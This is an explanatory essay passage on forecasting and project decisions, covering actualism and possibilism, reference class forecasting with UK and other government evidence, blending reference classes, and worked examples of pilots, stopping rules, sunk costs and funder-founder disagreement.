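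Philosophers called actualists think he should decline, because what he would freely do later affects what he ought to do now. Possibilists think he should accept and write the review, because he could do so, and is still obliged to despite his bad habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a similar example about an ex-partner's wedding. The best thing you could do is go and be pleasant, but if you go, you will choose to get drunk and ruin the day.

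Actualism protects the editor, but it also lets the professor escape work by being unreliable. Possibilism doesn't excuse him, but if he follows only the first half of its advice and accepts, he causes the worst result. *Probabilism* proposes a third answer that is compatible with the idea that a free choice must be open until someone makes it. Even if it isn't yet settled whether the professor will delay, he can consider how likely he is to do so. If a late review would do twice as much harm as a prompt one would do good, he should accept only if he is more than two-thirds likely to finish on time.

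For planning, this seems right. The editor needs to know when the review will arrive, and the professor's record is better evidence of that than his resolve. But the record doesn't determine what he will do this time, because he can change the conditions that led to it. He could block the internet while he writes, or promise a colleague a few pages every Friday.

Marušić largely agrees about the professor. In *Evidence and Agency*, he accepts that it may be wrong for the professor to promise the review unless he does something to make the promise credible, and that people who take such precautions have to look at themselves as an observer would. This concession applies to most ambitious projects, since most need precautions of some kind. If the professor has finished only three of his last ten reviews on time, he should decline the next one unless something changes. If he has since started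 blocking the internet and finished nine out of ten on time, he has good reason to accept, and the editor can believe him without trusting his willpower.

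## How should base rates and ability enter a plan?

Governments planning railways need a formal procedure such as reference class forecasting, which bases estimates on the recorded results of comparable projects that other people have finished. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps. Planners choose a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new one, find out how results in that class varied, and decide where the new project belongs among them.

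Suppose a promoter estimates that a railway will cost £4 billion. By the figures in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), a government willing to accept an even chance of an overrun should add 40 percent and budget £5.6 billion. To cut the risk to one in ten, it should budget £6.7 billion. Past overruns already include the cost of events such as flooded tunnels and bankrupt contractors, so nobody has to predict them individually.

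Planners should account for ability when they place the project within its class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a version of the method in which they do this by judgement, which could let the promoter's optimism back in. It is safer to adjust only for things that have predicted results before. Suppose a builder's earlier railways went over budget by 10 percent on average, compared with 40 percent for the class, and builders have usually kept about 30 percent of such an advantage on their next project. Allowing for this regression toward the mean, the planners should take 9 points off the class average and expect an overrun of 31 percent. They should make no adjustment for a builder's energy or vision until someone shows that builders with those qualities had smaller overruns.

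British guidance also lets a team lower its estimate by preventing particular problems. In an example from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), planners estimate that an unusual civil engineering project will cost £100 million and add 66 percent to correct for optimism, making £166 million. They then identify a risk that would add £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. The basic cost rises to £110 million and the allowance for optimism falls from £66 million to £36 million, bringing the total to £146 million.

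The team's allowance is reduced because it removed one cause of overruns, not because of its general ability. The £30 million reduction may still be too large, since a risk with an even chance of happening would have cost only £15 million on average. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, finds no statistical basis for deciding how much such precautions should reduce the allowance.

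### Does the procedure improve estimates?

Britain's Treasury began requiring corrections for optimism in 2003, and the Department for Transport adopted reference class forecasting the next year. Denmark soon also made it compulsory, and Cantarelli and colleagues list seven other countries whose governments have used it on individual projects. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes an analysis of 25 completed road projects, which researchers carried out with the government's permission.

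Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, reports that the average overrun in Britain was 38 percent for 50 large public projects before the change and 5 percent for 39 transport projects approved after it. But 35 of the later projects were roads, which tend to have modest overruns anyway. The method also aims for realistic budgets rather than cheaper projects. It adds money to every budget, which reduces overruns even if the projects cost as much as before.

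Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones, whose planners had used computer simulations of risk instead. British budgets were meant to be enough half the time, and 62 percent of the projects stayed within them. American budgets were meant to be enough 70 percent of the time, but only 53 percent of projects stayed within them. With so few projects, luck could easily explain why the British did better than their target, but it is unlikely to explain the American shortfall. But the two countries may differ in other ways, and Park's data leave out cancelled projects.

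Individual results remained very uncertain. The British projects ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over. The government had largely corrected the average error, but it still could not predict which projects would go wrong.

Other studies had mixed results. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, the method improved early estimates for 420 public buildings in Turkey, but statistical models did better once the designs were complete. Iceland's road authority had little to gain from the method because its estimates were already fairly accurate. The method did not improve estimates for one very large Danish project, which the researcher blamed on the politics of producing them. For nine American nuclear plants being dismantled, traditional estimates were sometimes better at moderate levels of confidence, but the reference class did better when planners wanted more protection against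 an overrun.

Promoters can also adapt to the correction by lowering their estimates. A promoter who knows that the government will add 40 percent can submit £3.5 billion instead of £4 billion for a railway that will cost £5.6 billion. The corrected budget is then £4.9 billion, and the railway still goes 14 percent over. Flyvbjerg doubts that the method helps much where promoters understate costs on purpose. Kahneman told Park that it should help even there, provided an independent body checks the figures.

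More cautious estimates can make governments reject good projects. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022), in *Is there a net economic loss from employing reference class forecasting*, examined 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed. Reference class forecasting would have prevented some projects that were worth less than they cost, but it would also have rejected worthwhile ones, and the lost benefits exceeded the savings. Errors in the projects' estimated value came mostly from the forecasts of benefits and had little to do with costs. A planner who corrects only the costs can therefore make a worse decision, even if the new cost estimate is better.

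### Using several classes

The forecaster David Manheim thinks that a person's idea of what causes an event determines which past cases look relevant. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), he asks how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. Men in North Korea live to 68 on average. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators might be a better reference class than relatives, and dictators of small nuclear powers better still, but narrowing the class this way soon leaves only Kim. Manheim recommends consulting several models instead of searching for the one correct class.

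Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) had proposed much the same procedure. A visitor choosing a restaurant in San Francisco might combine its online reviews, a friend's opinion and their usual taste in food, giving the most weight to whichever has predicted best. They can then adjust for what they know about the particular case. If they have just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet, for example, they should expect to enjoy dinner less than the reviews suggest.

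For the software that monitors a nuclear waste store, the risk of going more than 50 percent over budget was 18 percent based on IT projects and about 50 percent based on nuclear waste stores. A planner who gives the IT projects three times as much weight would put the risk at about 26 percent. The average always falls between the two rates, so it suits a planner who is unsure which class is the better comparison. But if being an IT project and being at a nuclear site each add their own risks, the true figure could be higher than both. The planner should use separate evidence, such as a builder's record, to adjust the odds after averaging, rather than average it in as another class.

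Choosing the weights is hard. One reader of Manheim's essay pointed out that some classes are much less relevant than others and closely related classes shouldn't count as independent. If three classes consist mostly of the same projects, together they should get little more weight than one. Another reader offered $100 to anyone who could work out how to choose the weights. Manheim replied that understanding the causes matters more. When forecasting share prices in a tournament, he had used the expectations implied by the prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares later. He says he easily beat forecasters who had built their own models from past prices.

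Some evidence supports starting with a reference class and then adding inside information. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which a forecast that combined the two had smaller errors than either alone, though the study used simulated decisions, not real projects. The method is less useful when the new project is very unlike the old ones. According to *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018), it doesn't apply to nuclear plants with radically different designs. Researchers estimating the cost of fusion plants, which nobody has built, have suggested using other projects of similar novelty and complexity for comparison.

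### From an estimate to a decision

Whether to go ahead with a project depends on its cost and payoff as well as its odds. Suppose a project costs 10, pays 100 if it succeeds, and has a 5 percent chance of success. Committing the full 10 would return 5 on average, for an average loss of 5.

Now suppose the team's record doubles its odds of success, which is roughly what one earlier success did for venture-backed founders. The odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19, or a 9.5 percent chance. The project needs a 10 percent chance to break even, so it still loses about 0.5 on average.

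The team could instead run a pilot that costs 1. Suppose 90 percent of the projects that would succeed if carried through pass the pilot, along with 20 percent of those that would fail. Out of 1,000 projects with the original 5 percent chance of success, 50 would succeed, and 45 of those pass. Of the 950 that would fail, 190 pass. A project that passes therefore has a 45 in 235 chance of success, or about 19 percent, and is worth the further cost of 10.

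For each project at the start, the average result is

0.045 × 100 − 0.235 × 10 − 1 = 1.15

| Team | Chance at the start | Average result of committing at once | Average result with a pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | −5 | +1.15 |
| With doubled odds | 9.5% | −0.5 | +4.9 |

The pilot makes the project worthwhile even for an ordinary team, but it lowers the overall success rate from 5 to 4.5 percent because a few viable projects fail the test. The gain comes from spending less on failures, as with AstraZeneca's stricter selection of drug candidates.

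The pilot also makes it less important to know exactly how able the team is. With these costs and pass rates, running it first is the best choice for anyone who puts the initial chance of success between about 4 and 41 percent. So a sceptic who says 5 percent and a founder who says 40 percent can agree to run the pilot, and its result will be better evidence for them to discuss than the founder's character.

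### Deciding when to stop

All of that gain depends on stopping when the pilot fails. If the team carries on regardless, it loses 6 on average, which is worse than not running the pilot. Continuing after one in six failed pilots is enough to wipe out the average gain of 1.15.

The main argument for setting the pass mark before the pilot is that nobody yet knows which standard would favour the project. Afterwards, a team that narrowly missed can nearly always find something unusual about the test to explain the result, and some of those explanations will be true. A committed team may have good reasons to require stronger evidence than an observer would before giving up, but it can also set that threshold in advance.

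A premortem can help a team decide what to test. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe it as assuming, before work begins, that a project has finished ten months late, and then explaining why. They call premortems highly effective at revealing problems and cite 1989 research suggesting that this way of thinking can improve decisions. If Kahneman's team had tried one, somebody might have mentioned that the ministry could lose interest, and the team could have asked for a firm commitment before writing more chapters.

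Premortems don't show how likely each problem is, though, and people can be too optimistic even when they try to imagine the worst, as the psychology students were about their theses. It makes sense to use the past record to set the schedule and budget, and the premortem to decide what to watch for.

A stopping rule should compare the current chance of success with the cost still to come, taking account of what the team could sell or use elsewhere. It should ignore money already spent. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) tells officials to leave such sunk costs out of a decision, because nothing they do can change them. Leaving them out can favor finishing as well as quitting. Suppose a team has spent 8 of the 10 and its chance of success has fallen to 5 percent. Spending the last 2 for a 5 percent chance at 100 is still worthwhile. If the remaining work would cost 8 instead, the team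 should stop.

Ignoring sunk costs can also reward a promoter for a low estimate. Suppose a bridge would be worth 100, and its promoter says it will cost 80. After spending 80, the government learns that finishing will cost another 70. Finishing is now the right decision, because the government gets a bridge worth 100 for another 70, but it will have paid 150 in total. A realistic estimate would have prevented the loss only if the government had received it before construction began.

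### Many projects or one

A funder who backs 100 independent projects like the one in the example, each with a pilot, will on average spend about 335 (100 on pilots and 235 on the projects that pass) and bring in about 450 from four or five successes. The funder has a 1 percent chance of having no successes, compared with 95.5 percent for a founder with one such project.

The World Bank's dams show how gains can outweigh failures across a large group of projects. In *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023) report that 75 percent of the dams did better than expected and 25 percent failed, with gains of $11.3 billion and losses of $2.3 billion. However, most of the dams succeeded, so the bank was not backing projects with a low chance of success.

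A portfolio reduces the risk of ending with nothing, but it doesn't raise the expected return of the projects in it. If the funder skipped the pilots and committed fully to all 100 projects, it would still lose 500 on average. Spreading money also doesn't help much when the projects depend on the same thing, such as a new technology or a continuing boom, because they may all fail together.

The average can be a poor guide for someone with only one attempt. Park notes that an expected value is the average result of repeating a project many times, which planners can rarely do. Running a cheap pilot first doesn't make it safe to bet everything on the full project. After passing the pilot, the project in the example returns nearly twice its cost on average, but someone who staked everything on one such project, and then staked all the winnings on another, would be left with nothing 96 percent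 of the time.

Pilots can also mislead. A team may give the pilot its best staff and its easiest site, or the full project may face problems that don't arise on a small scale. Kahneman's team had taught a few trial lessons, but even excellent lessons would not have shown whether the ministry would still want the book eight years later. If 60 percent of the unviable projects passed the pilot instead of 20 percent, a pass would raise the chance of success from 5 percent to only about 7 percent. That is below the 10 percent needed to continue, so the pilot would waste money.

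The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. In the staged plan, about 19 percent of projects go ahead and then fail. If each of those failures did more than about 6 units of harm to bystanders, the harm would outweigh the average gain of 1.15. Even when the total is positive, the people who bear the losses may get none of the benefits and may never have agreed to the risk. Stopping after a failed pilot also would not undo any irreversible harm the pilot had done.

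### Why a funder and a founder can disagree

A founder and a funder can agree on the odds and still make different choices, because the founder may lose years of work and most of their savings, while the funder loses one investment out of a hundred. They can also reasonably disagree about the odds, because they have different evidence.

A founder who knows that the pilot passed should put the chance that the project is viable at 19 percent. A funder who has only the founder's word should put it lower, because founders whose pilots failed may also report success. Suppose a third of them do, along with everyone whose pilot passed. Out of 1,000 projects, 235 founders report a success truthfully and 255 falsely. About 47 of these 490 projects are viable, so the funder should put the chance at 9.5 percent, just below the break-even point.

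The funder isn't accusing this founder of lying, and the founder isn't overconfident. Arguing harder won't help much, because founders whose pilots failed can argue just as hard. But if the funder helps choose the pass mark and an independent person runs the pilot, the funder and founder will have the same evidence. The funder could pay for the pilot first and promise the rest of the money only if it passes. An able founder with no record could then earn the money without first persuading anyone that they are exceptional.
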